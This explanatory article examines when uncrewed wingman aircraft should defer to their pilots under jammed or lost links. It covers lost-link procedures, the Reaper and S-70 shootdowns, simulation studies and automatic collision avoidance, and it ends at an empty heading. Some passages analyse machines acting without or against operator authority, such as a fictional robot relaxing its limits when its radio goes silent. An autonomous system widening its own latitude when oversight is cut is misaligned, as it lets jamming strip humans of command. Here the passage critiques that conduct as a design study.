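# When an AI Wingman Should Defer to Its Pilot Under Degraded Communication

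## Authority, radio links and the meaning of deference

An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and takes its tasks from the fighter's crew by radio. The U.S. Air Force calls these aircraft collaborative combat aircraft. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, describes them as semi-autonomous aircraft with a changeable mix of sensors and weapons that would give the service more aircraft for a war with an opponent such as China and be cheap enough that it could lose some. The lead pilot is the pilot in a crewed aircraft who gives the wingman its tasks. Other people, in another aircraft or on the ground, may also have authority to command it, and "operator" covers all of them. A human wingman is a person flying in the wingman's role.

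The lead pilot gives an uncrewed wingman tasks rather than steering it with a stick. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable, and a second layer, called mission autonomy, works out how to carry out each task. Penney compares this to the way a flight lead commands a formation of four fighters, telling the other pilots what to do but not how to set their throttles. The arrangement depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to break in war. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the aircraft does when the lead pilot's decision is late, missing, forged or in conflict with another order.

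### One mission, four kinds of decision

In a hypothetical but ordinary mission, a fighter patrols over the sea with two wingmen thirty kilometres ahead. Its radar shows an unidentified aircraft to the north. The lead pilot selects the nearer wingman on a cockpit display and tells it to identify the contact, stay south of a given line and hold fire. The instructions go in a short message over a data link such as Link 16, the primary data link for American combat aircraft according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025). The wingman's software checks the task against fuel and position and sends a reply.

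Human pilots have a settled form for that reply, and Penney wants engineers to model the machine's reply on it. A human wingman acknowledges and complies, or answers "negative" or "unable" and briefly gives the reason. An experienced wingman may propose a better plan, but the flight lead can always overrule it. Pilots consider refusing an order that cannot work to be routine, not disobedient.

Four decisions come up on the way north. An airliner crosses the wingman's path. A thunderstorm lies on the planned route. A second contact appears, heading for the tanker behind the fighter, and someone has to decide whether the wingman should drop its first task to deal with it. Then the original contact turns out to be hostile, and someone has to decide whether to fire.

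The wingman must turn within seconds to avoid the airliner. Its own sensors provide the relevant facts and an unnecessary turn usually does little harm, so designers can give the machine permanent authority to make that turn. There are minutes to decide how to avoid the storm. The wingman's radar may show the storm better than the fighter's does, but the lead pilot may know that another friendly formation is using the gap the software would choose. A sensible split lets the software pick any route within limits that a person set beforehand.

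Whether to change the task depends on the whole mission, and the wingman lacks data on most of it. U.S. Air Force doctrine for people offers a useful distinction: subordinates may modify their assigned tasks, but the superior keeps the authority to change the mission's purpose. Firing is different because it cannot be undone, and a mistaken identification can kill people who had no part in the fight. Governments also sort weapons into legal categories by how much a human still does after activating them.

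A single label such as "autonomous" is therefore not very useful, because the same aircraft can have full authority to avoid collisions and none to fire missiles. The four kinds of authority can also conflict. For example, a hard turn to avoid the airliner may carry the wingman across the line it was ordered to stay south of.

### How the link fails

Civil aviation has the clearest vocabulary for this. In 2021 the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted standards for the link between a remotely piloted aircraft and its pilot, applicable by November 2026 according to a conference document of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. National regulators turn such standards into law. For example, the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) defines an interruption as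 any period when the link is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or lacking in integrity. If the link recovers within a set time after the interruption begins, the flight continues as before. Otherwise the system enters a lost-link state, which lasts until the remote pilot deliberately ends it, even if the signal returns sooner.

Delay can make an order out of date even when every message arrives whole. The lead pilot gives orders from an old picture, and the aircraft receives them in a newer situation. At 250 metres a second, with a two-second delay in each direction, a wingman travels a kilometre between the sensor reading and the arrival of the order based on it, not counting the time the pilot takes to decide. Delay can also reverse two orders, so that "break off" arrives before the "go" it cancels. The civil rules require time stamps, which let the receiving computer work out how old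 an order is, but not whether the pilot would still give it.

When the link drops in and out, the aircraft has no record of an order that never arrived, and a lead pilot who receives no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the order or the acknowledgement was lost. Adding more acknowledgements does not solve this, because the last one sent could itself be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

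One-way loss takes two forms, which look different from the cockpit. If the wingman can receive but not send, it keeps carrying out orders while its symbol freezes on the display, and the lead pilot may assume it is lost. If it can send but not receive, the display looks normal, with live position and video, but none of the pilot's orders arrive. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority requires monitors in both the aircraft and the pilot's station, with separate alerts for lost transmission and lost reception.

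Jamming is radio noise that an enemy transmits on the link's frequencies. From the missing messages alone, neither end can distinguish it from a broken antenna or from the wingman's own body blocking the signal in a turn. But the right response depends heavily on the cause, because a blocked signal returns when the aircraft levels out, while jamming lasts as long as the enemy chooses and was probably timed to coincide with an attack.

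During spoofing, the sending of forged messages, the link still looks healthy at both ends, so a wingman that carries out every valid-looking order will carry out the enemy's. The civil rules require the link to let the aircraft establish "unambiguously and at any time" that an authorised station controls it. Cryptographic checks can prove that the right equipment sent an order, but not that the right person was at the controls or that this person had true information.

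The wingman may also get no answer because the pilot is too busy to reply, which no link monitor detects. For example, the radio may work and the wingman's request for permission may have reached the fighter while the lead pilot is dodging a missile. By the civil definitions the link is in its nominal state, so the lost-link clock never starts. The silence may mean no, not yet, or that nobody has read the request.

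Penney's distinction between two styles of command shows why this problem is hard to eliminate through design. Directive control specifies each action. Flight leads use it with new human wingmen, and it takes up much of the leads' attention because they have to think through flying the wingman's aircraft as well as their own. Descriptive control gives the objective and leaves the rest to the subordinate. Penney points out that software most needs directive control in confusing and unforeseen situations, when the pilot has the least attention to spare for it.

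### Deference and its two errors

Deference means carrying out the operator's decision, or waiting for it, when the machine's own estimate favours something else. If the wingman turns north on an order but its software would have turned north anyway, the turn is not evidence of deference. Deference is tested only when the operator and the machine disagree, and the machine can err by waiting when it should act, or the reverse.

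People with working radios also make the first error. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) describes a case from March 1994, when Bosnian Serb artillery shelled French troops of the United Nations force near Bihac. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help. The UN representative who had to approve the strike took several hours while he looked for a political solution, and many French soldiers were injured. Approval came at midnight, but the strike was then cancelled because of bad weather, communication problems and the difficulty of finding the targets again. The same publication also describes a case in which bomber crews followed orders they knew were contributing to their losses. Headquarters in Nebraska planned most of the B-52 raids on North Vietnam in Operation Linebacker II and sent the bombers in on the same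 heading and altitude in successive attacks. The enemy shot down or damaged 24 aircraft.

The U.S. Air Force chose both cases to argue for delegation, so they are one-sided. The mission over the sea could easily produce the opposite error. Suppose the lead pilot learns by voice radio that the contact is a neutral patrol aircraft, but the message relaying this to the wingman is among those lost when the link drops. A minute later, the wingman's software classifies the contact as hostile, and the wingman fires.

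How far an AI wingman should defer to its operator depends on how likely the operator is to be right, informed and reachable, and on how much harm could come from waiting or from being wrong. The wingman can't always wait for permission, because anyone with a jammer could then paralyse it, but if it never waits, the operator is no longer in command. Engineers can quantify this trade-off, but even without numbers, the balance clearly differs by type of decision. Waiting for permission to avoid a collision is nearly always worse than acting without it. Waiting for permission to fire is usually better, with exceptions such as when an enemy is shooting at the lead pilot.

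When the silence has lasted for a set time, an aircraft can continue with the last order, hold where it is, go home, or use delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to take a stated kind of decision under stated conditions. Small drones already do most of these in sequence. In PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the safety manual for an open-source autopilot, a drone under manual control that loses the signal flies on with the last stick position until a timeout expires, so the timeout must be short. By default it then holds, hovering or circling, so the user has time to notice and step in. After that it returns, lands or, at the extreme, shuts off its controllers. Operators on long flights can lengthen the hold so that a brief dropout does not trigger these later actions.

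Every response to a lost link has drawbacks over hostile territory. If the wingman continues, it may carry out a decision that the pilot has already withdrawn. If it circles, it is an easy target. If it goes home, usually along a fixed lost-link route, it leaves the fight, and an enemy who knows the procedure can force wingmen to leave by jamming their links. Delegated authority keeps the aircraft useful, but whoever granted it did so hours earlier and could not foresee everything. However, different functions can follow different rules. A wingman out of contact could avoid collisions freely, choose its route within limits, finish the reconnaissance it had already begun and keep its missiles disabled.

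### How people manage without a radio

Fighter pilots handle lost communications by agreeing beforehand what each will do, in what Penney calls "contracts". Rocking the wings may mean "rejoin", or another cue may switch the formation to an alternative plan that relies on exact timing instead of talking. The mission objective, the rules of engagement and the briefing limit what a human wingman may do while communications are down. She wants the same for uncrewed wingmen, provided the people writing the plan understand the software's limits.

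Higher up the chain of command, the equivalent is commander's intent, a short statement of a mission's purpose and limits for subordinates who cannot ask for orders. The U.S. Air Force's version states what to accomplish but not how. The shortest example in its doctrine dates from 11 September 2001, when a helicopter commander on the American east coast was told to "go help Americans". His crews flew rescue and medical support missions for seven days without asking for further instructions. Kikuchi, in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, argues that the U.S. Navy and Air Force formally adopted this style of command partly because they expected China, and to a lesser degree Russia, to attack American command links.

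Intent alone does not give anyone new authority when contact fails; the plan has to provide for it. The U.S. Air Force calls such provisions conditions-based authorities. They are often limited in duration and are identified in plans that authorised commanders have approved. Commanders also set restraints (what subordinates cannot do) and constraints (what they must do). The doctrine warns that too little authority tempts people to exceed their limits, and that too much produces chaotic, uncoordinated operations. Software with a hard limit will not exceed it, so too little authority may instead make the machine useless.

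Nuclear operations are an exception and stay under tight control. Commanders may also keep decisions to themselves when subordinates lack the knowledge or awareness to make them, a condition that fits a wingman with a broken link fairly well.

Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, gives the best account of why delegation works. Subordinates can decide alone because they see what the commander sees. He therefore wants Air Force units to share information closely but decentralise decisions. His model is the Royal Air Force in 1940, whose network of radar stations, observers and filter rooms spread one picture of the incoming raids, while local sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them. This is hard to apply to an uncrewed wingman under jamming, because the shared picture and the permission to act travel over the same link and fail together.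 The case for letting the wingman decide alone then rests on what it received before the link failed and on what its own sensors show, and that case weakens by the minute as the stored picture goes out of date.

### Whether a machine can follow intent

The U.S. Air Force complains that recent operations reduced delegation to contracted decisions of the form "if this, then you can do that", and it asks for more latitude. But if-then permissions are the easiest kind of delegated authority to write into software and check. The dispute is over whether a machine can safely be given more latitude.

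Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people can stay in command of a military robot without a continuous link to it. Debate about such robots has long centred on "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight of a system's actions by a person able to intervene. That oversight needs a continuous link, so it fails under jamming, and the link gives an enemy a target. They propose meaningful human command instead, in which a person sets purpose, priorities and limits, and the machine acts on its own within them. Accountability stays with the people in the chain of command.

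Their argument uses a fictional case. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. He orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust on the track reveals the vehicle's position, so it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the path, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails in a radio dead zone, and takes the detour at once. The message reaches the commander partway through the detour, and he approves.

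Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, the military term for acting independently within the commander's intent. The example is more problematic than they acknowledge. The vehicle's message described the casualty as stable, so backing up slightly to regain the signal was at least worth considering. The commander's later approval of the result does not show that the vehicle had the authority to turn off the track when it did. The software relaxed its limits because the radio was silent, and in an armed aircraft that rule would let an enemy widen the aircraft's freedom of action by jamming it. A detour is also a choice of route, the kind of decision where mistakes are easiest to undo. The order did not cover what to do if the notification failed, and one more sentence in the briefing would have fixed this.

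Drawing on this story and a literature review, the paper revises Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command a machine can meet. Bunker had answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. The paper changes all four to "yes", with the qualification that understanding means functional confidence and initiative stays bounded. It agrees with him that the answer for mutual trust is no, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. But a story in which the vehicle interprets its orders correctly cannot be evidence that real vehicles will. The paper concedes that research measures shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has yet defined the machine's understanding, let alone measured it. Penney's worry is another reason for doubt, since many machine-learning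 systems fail badly when conditions differ from those in training, and such conditions are likely when a link is lost in combat.

Hepworth and colleagues would give robots the equivalent of a rank to show which operations they suit and how much initiative they may take. American doctrine leaves little room for that. The U.S. Air Force allows control authority to be delegated only between commanders, and Galey likewise treats command as a matter of human judgment. The closest human parallel to the authority a wingman could have is that of the Air Force's mission commander, who leads a large formation in the air without command responsibility for its units and always acts on a superior's authority.

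## Lost-link procedures, from fixed routes to cooperating aircraft

Air forces have long experience of armed aircraft that stop receiving commands, having flown large remotely piloted aircraft over war zones since the 1990s. The best documented are the American MQ-9 Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator. A pilot and a sensor operator control each one over a satellite link from a ground station, often in the United States. The aircraft has an autopilot but no mission autonomy, so when commands stop, it can only fly a plan that the crew loaded earlier.

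### From the first missed command to the runway

Before any loss of link, the pilot enters an "emergency mission" that the aircraft carries out by itself if the satellite link fails, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Predator that disappeared in 2017. Pilots keep updating this plan during the flight (Popular Science, *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan*, 2009). They need to because a route that was safe an hour ago may now lead through a mountain or into another country. According to CFI Notebook, a website for flight instructors, a plan should include at least a route, points to orbit, altitudes, communications procedures, and places to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft.

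When commands stop, the aircraft flies on until the lost-link timer runs out. Meanwhile the crew works through an emergency checklist to get the link back, warns air traffic control, and may ask radar stations or nearby fighters to look for the aircraft.

If the link is still dead, the aircraft turns onto its stored route. In 2006 the procedure for the Predator B, as US border agents called their MQ-9s, began with a climb to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres), Flight International reported. The extra height keeps the aircraft clear of terrain and extends its radio range. According to Warwick, who covered the crash of one of these aircraft, it should then have flown through emergency waypoints to a safe area closer to its base and circled there. If 30 minutes passed without contact, it was to come down at a place the crew had programmed. Over a war zone the wait can be much longer. Air & Space Forces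 Magazine describes aircraft that fly a triangular pattern until they are close to minimum fuel and only then return to base.

An aircraft that loses its link flies home mostly to try to regain it. Near the airfield, a separate launch and recovery crew can reach the aircraft by direct radio, without the satellite, and land it.

That radio can fail too, and an aircraft on a runway has no time to circle. In one accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, an MQ-9's uplink failed three seconds after it touched down. The crew heard a loud beep and saw a red warning, and the aircraft switched to built-in instructions for losing the link at high speed, which set the engine automatically. The accident cost $21.5 million. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) describes an accident in Kuwait in September 2020, caused when another American crew tried to launch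 a second MQ-9 on the same frequency as one that was slowing down after landing. The first aircraft lost its uplink, swung left and ran off the runway.

These procedures give the aircraft very little authority. It flies itself along a route that a person chose, and the mission stops. Nobody can fire the weapons, and since 2012 a Pentagon directive has also restricted what armed systems may attack by themselves after a link fails. The aircraft has no judgement of its own to set aside in deference to the pilot. It carries out a decision that the pilot made earlier and can no longer take back.

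### Why controllers and enemies both want the route

Air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft away from one that nobody is steering, which is much easier if the crew has told them beforehand what fixed route it will follow. Some aircraft also switch their transponder, the device that identifies them on radar, to code 7400, which signals a lost link. These measures help less when every type of aircraft behaves differently. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a 2012 student project for the research organisation MITRE, found that manufacturers and operators were using different procedures, and proposed a standard one.

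A known route does not help if the aircraft cannot fly it. Accident investigators found that in April 2006 the pilot of a border-patrol Predator B in Arizona switched control consoles without first matching the lever positions. A lever on the new console was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped when he switched. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. He turned off the ground station so that the lost-link procedure would take over. The procedure called for a climb, but the aircraft could not climb without an engine and kept descending until it crashed within 100 yards of a house.

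The transponder had stopped about six minutes before controllers lost the aircraft on radar altogether. They did not know exactly where it was while it tried to fly its lost-link route, according to FlightGlobal. The pilot's choice to cut the link was understandable, since he no longer understood the aircraft and engineers had designed the lost-link procedure for emergencies. But cutting the link also ended his chance to find the lever and restart the engine.

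Predictable lost-link routes help enemies as well as controllers. If jamming reliably puts an aircraft into a steady triangle for hours, the enemy knows roughly how it will move. Commanders could change the route for every flight and share it only with friendly controllers. This would hide the triangle's location, but an enemy who jammed several flights could still learn the pattern, so these measures would only delay the discovery. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Iraqi insurgents tapped a Predator's feed in 2009, before the U.S. Air Force encrypted its control links. The magazine calls today's remotely piloted aircraft unfit for heavily contested airspace, partly because they depend on long-range links.

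### The Reaper over Afghanistan, September 2009

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission. The aircraft was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area in the north. The first official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, includes little else except that the Reaper hit a mountainside and that nobody reported civilian injuries.

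Chivers, Gall and colleagues gave a fuller account of the flight in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, using classified military reports that WikiLeaks released in July 2010. The Reaper carried Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs, and its pilot was at a base in the United States. After the satellite link failed, the pilot repeatedly tried to regain control. As a last resort, commanders sent an F-15E fighter to shoot the aircraft down before it reached Tajikistan. Controllers chose an unpopulated area for the shootdown, and the fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine.

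Then the satellite link came back, too late to save the aircraft, but in time for the controllers to steer it into a remote mountainside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives the same sequence, but it drew on the same newspaper investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

None of these accounts explains why the crew lost control. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, reported soon afterwards that the U.S. Air Force did not know how or why it had happened. Popular Science inferred that the failsafe measures had failed. That conclusion is hard to avoid, because a Reaper that circles and then heads home should not end up near the Tajik border. But several faults would have looked the same from outside. The stored route could have been wrong, the software might never have registered the link as lost,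 or some other failure might have left the aircraft unable to turn. The link returned just after the missile struck, which is suggestive, but the published accounts do not connect the two events or mention jamming.

It is much clearer who held authority at the end. In Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, a military spokesman said that commanders ordered the shootdown only after exhausting every way of regaining control. The Reaper had no self-destruct mechanism, and the function that lets operators wipe its data remotely might not have worked once the link was dead. The last override was therefore a missile from another aircraft. That worked because the U.S. Air Force had a fighter within reach, enough time to use it and no enemy aircraft to worry about.

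Eight years later, an MQ-1 Predator vanished before anyone could intervene. About 16 hours into the mission, a new crew lost both video and control roughly a minute after taking over. The aircraft had been flying normally at 13,000 feet. The crew asked radar stations and a nearby fighter to search around the last known position and along the emergency route, but none of them could find the aircraft. Engineers found no sign of a malfunction in the ground station's data logs. The investigating officer concluded that, for unknown reasons, the link had failed and the crew could not restore it. Without the wreckage, he could not determine whether the aircraft had started its emergency mission.

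It is hard to say how often lost-link procedures fail. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, lists 228 crashes of large military drones from 2010 to 2018 and attributes 18 of them to a lost link. Many entries come from press reports and give no cause, so the true number is probably higher. Popular Science described lost links as frequent for Predators, which suggests that most ended without an accident, but the list omits flights on which the procedure worked, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

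### The S-70 over Ukraine, October 2024

The Russian S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is closer to a wingman than the Reaper is. It weighs more than 20 tonnes, first flew in 2019 and works with the Su-57, Russia's newest fighter. According to Jennings's *Ukraine conflict*, the Russian defence ministry describes it as flying ahead of the fighter and sending sensor information back to the pilot.

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, filmed two white trails high in the sky, one behind the other. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes a third streak leaving the rear aircraft and hitting the one in front. Ukrainian investigators found the wreckage of an S-70 in Ukrainian-controlled territory, about 20 kilometres from the front line. Photographs from the site showed part of what looked like a glide bomb.

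Early reports were confused. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported Ukrainian forces' claim that they had shot down a Russian warplane, which a local official identified as a bomber. The videos and wreckage suggest instead that a Russian aircraft destroyed a Russian drone. Most commentators think the trailing aircraft was an Su-57, although Jennings notes that its type cannot be confirmed from the footage.

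The reason for the shot has to be inferred. Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials who said that the S-70 had malfunctioned on a test flight and the accompanying aircraft had destroyed it for safety. The munitions in the wreckage suggest a combat mission, though both could be true if Russia was testing the aircraft in combat. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that analysts thought the Russians had most likely lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Neither government had commented officially. Loss of control fits the evidence fairly well, because an air force has few other reasons to destroy one of perhaps four prototypes. The evidence for jamming is much weaker, since a broken receiver or a software fault would have produced the same video.

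It is also unclear whether the S-70 was following a lost-link route, had left one or never had one. If it had a safe route home, either the route did not work or the Russians did not trust it enough to wait. The BBC article suggests that they fired to keep the aircraft out of enemy hands as it flew into a zone covered by Ukrainian air defences. If so, they fired too late, because the wreckage fell where Ukrainian engineers could study it.

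A fighter flying close to a drone should be able to hold a stronger link to it than a pilot on another continent can by satellite. Ukrainian aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground base to extend the drone's range. In that case, the nearby pilot may not have been in command of the drone, which would have depended on two radio links, either of which could fail.

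### How much a bad link costs

*Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used simulation to study how performance changes as a link gradually gets worse. Accident reports cannot show this because they describe individual failures. In the system, called OPS-USERS, one person supervises several uncrewed vehicles that search an area for targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. Planning software divides up the tasks. The operator identifies targets, approves new plans, confirms each weapon launch and answers chat messages.

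An earlier experiment had studied the workload of human participants on the same simulator. Testing a wide range of communication failures would have taken too many sessions to be practical with people, so Southern built a computer model of an average operator. The model drew its response times from log-normal distributions fitted to the human data, so most responses were fairly quick and a few were very slow. Southern first compared the model's results with the participants' on area covered, targets found and hostile targets destroyed, and found no statistically significant difference.

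The main experiment then varied the communication network, the artificial delays added to messages, and how often the software prompted the operator to consider a new plan over many simulated missions. In one network every member could communicate with every other, another divided them into groups, and a third used a less connected "round-robin" pattern. Southern measured success by the share of the area covered, the share of targets found, the proportion of time that the vehicles kept track of targets, and the share of hostile targets destroyed.

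Good communication improved area coverage and target finding only slightly, and neither kept getting worse as failures increased. But performance at tracking and destroying targets declined as delays grew, and it declined more when the network had fewer connections.

The likely explanation is that information about a moving target goes out of date quickly, while a search plan does not. Unsearched ground does not move, so a vehicle out of contact can keep searching its share. Destroying a target also requires the operator's confirmation, which is another message that can arrive late. But tracking suffered too, so the confirmation step cannot be the whole explanation. The results suggest that a wingman could finish a search alone but should be much more cautious about pursuing a target on old information.

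Southern also tested whether the operator could make up for a poor link by replanning more often, and found no evidence of it. This counts against giving the pilot more control when communications get worse, because more frequent decisions do not help much if they all rest on late information.

The simulated operator is the weakest part of the study. Its response times came from a workload experiment, so matching that experiment does not show how people behave when their display is delayed. A real operator may repeat an order because nothing seems to have happened, or stop trusting the display. Failing to find a difference between the model and the participants is also weaker evidence than showing that they perform equally well.

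### Aircraft that replan together

Alternatively, a group of aircraft can cooperate by continuing to work on a shared plan when one or all of them lose contact with their operators. Each aircraft stores the objectives and limits, along with the last known position, fuel and weapons of the others. It sends short updates whenever a communication link is available, instead of depending on a continuous stream of video and commands.

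Suppose four aircraft are searching a coastline for radars and one develops an engine fault. It sends a brief message that it is leaving. The aircraft that receive the message update their copies of the plan, and the planning software divides the missing aircraft's stretch of coast among them, whereas a Reaper in the same position would have started flying a triangular pattern.

But cooperation itself requires communication, as Southern warned. If jamming splits the four aircraft into two pairs, both pairs may send an aircraft to the same radar, or each may leave it to the other. When contact returns, the software has to merge two plans that were both sensible given the information each pair had.

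Distributed Battle Management, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tried to manage degraded communication in mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. BAE Systems developed the software with DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to C4ISRNET, it combines the positions of friendly forces with the mission plan and monitors the state of the network. When bandwidth is low, it sends the most important messages first. If two aircraft cannot reach each other directly, it looks for a third to relay their messages. It also helps assign tasks across the team and manages the uncrewed aircraft's routes and sensor schedules.

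The partners made seven live flights during 11 days of testing. They reported that the teams kept a shared picture and coordinated their objectives even without full communications. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own summary, and it gives no failure rate or comparison with the same missions flown without the software. The software could recommend when and how to take a shot, but a person had to review the recommendation and decide whether to release weapons. An uncrewed aircraft out of contact could therefore stay near its target but could not attack until a person could respond.

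DARPA's CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme focused on groups of uncrewed aircraft under a single mission commander. In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018, up to six real aircraft worked with as many as 24 simulated ones against simulated air defences. The commander set the objectives, and when the testers cut off the group's communications and satellite navigation, the aircraft divided up the work and responded to targets that appeared without warning. By DARPA's account, they kept to the commander's plan without live direction. Because the attacks were mock ones, the tests did not settle whether a commander would authorise real strikes without live direction.

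Lockheed Martin's Have Raider demonstrations, also for the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested a single aircraft rather than a group. An experimental F-16 stood in for the uncrewed wingman. In the first demonstration, it flew in formation with a lead aircraft, left to carry out a mock ground attack, and then rejoined the lead. In Have Raider II, in 2017, the software had to plan the attack itself and change the plan as threats appeared. It also had to handle equipment failures, departures from the route and loss of communications. The mission software therefore treated a lost link as another change to plan around. The successful F-16 demonstration does not prove that the software can cope with an enemy who chooses when to jam.

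All three efforts give up some of the predictability that makes a fixed route useful. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes such autonomous systems as "logical, but not always predictable", because the software responds to its surroundings, its fuel and what its teammates are doing. Controllers and the lead pilot can no longer look up where the aircraft will go. A pilot who regains contact after ten minutes has to find out what the aircraft have done and are about to do before it is safe to give them a new order.

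## Automatic collision avoidance and the power to overrule a pilot

A lost-link procedure takes effect when nobody is giving orders, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters can take control from a pilot who has a hand on the stick. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground, often because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

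### From terrain map to pull-up

The F-16 carries a digital map of ground heights and already measures its own position and speed, so Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors. Skoog, who managed the test project at NASA, describes how the system works in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009). The software selects an area ahead of the aircraft, looks up the stored heights and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This produces a silhouette of the land ahead, in which a peak slightly to one side counts as if it were in front.

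Meanwhile, the software keeps predicting what would happen if the autopilot began a recovery now. In the prediction, the aircraft keeps moving as before for a short delay, then rolls to wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and climbs. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, external load and available thrust. The software compares this recovery path with the silhouette, adding margins for errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without interference, as long as a recovery would still clear it.

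The autopilot takes over at the last moment when recovery is still possible. Suppose an F-16 is in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second, losing 125 metres of height every second. If the roll takes one second and the pull-up uses about another 210 metres, the software can wait until the aircraft is about 335 metres above flat ground, plus the margins, which is less than three seconds before impact.

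After the climb, the pilot has control again. The military news site Defence Blog reports that the system needs no action from the pilot but includes a pilot override, so a conscious pilot can cancel a recovery. A pilot who feels disoriented can also start the recovery manually.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

Skoog gives three design requirements in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, so the system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain that this will not make things worse. The second is not to impede the pilot's mission. The third is to prevent collisions, which is the purpose of the system.

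The first requirement matters because the software may have the wrong position or a faulty map, and a pull-up based on either could cause an accident on an otherwise safe flight. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own data and equipment before it acts. When those checks fail, the order of priorities requires it to leave the aircraft alone, even though the pilot may then hit the ground.

The reason for putting the pilot's convenience ahead of the pilot's life is less obvious. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, a guide to this kind of software, cites research showing that pilots turn off automatic systems that constantly interfere with normal flying. For example, a system that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only 49% if pilots switched it off half the time, far fewer than a system that could prevent 90% and always stayed on. Unnecessary recoveries, known as nuisance fly-ups, can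 also distract or disorient a pilot, creating a new danger.

Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and fast, so an alarm based on height alone would go off constantly. Triggering only at the last moment largely solves this, because few pilots would still be flying towards the ground intentionally by then. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes how engineers used pilots' manual recoveries to help define a nuisance activation, and concludes that a design can essentially eliminate them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the laboratory's team decided early that the system had to be "nuisance free".

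Testers checked whether the system interfered with pilots as well as whether it recovered the aircraft. In 1998, an American and Swedish team flew an F-16 at the ground and at mountainsides in more than 350 manoeuvres over 29 flights, according to *F-16 Reference*, a page on an enthusiasts' website. One of the team's two aims was to find situations in which the system might interfere with normal tactical flying. By 2009, more than 40 evaluation pilots had flown with versions of the system, and the test aircraft had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries, including one in 1995 that saved the aircraft.

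For the next tests, Skoog's team measured how much longer the autopilot could have waited before a recovery became impossible. The team planned to start with a margin of at least four seconds and reduce it to no less than 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. A shorter margin means fewer nuisances but less room for error, so the second and third requirements conflict even in a well-designed system.

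### The record since 2014

The U.S. Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS in autumn 2014 (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). AFRL credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one of the earlier cases, an allied pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the F-16 rolled upright and recovered by itself. The pilot could not make a judgement for the machine to defer to, and nobody could have sent it an order in time.

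AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 fatalities from controlled flight into terrain. That is a developer's estimate, whereas the saves are real events. The count of saves is strong evidence that the override works when a pilot needs it, but only indirect evidence that pilots trust it, because it doesn't measure how often the system interrupted a pilot who was in no danger or how often pilots switched it off.

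Other services are adopting the system too. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will put it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft. Israel will soon install it on F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Two orders over Überlingen

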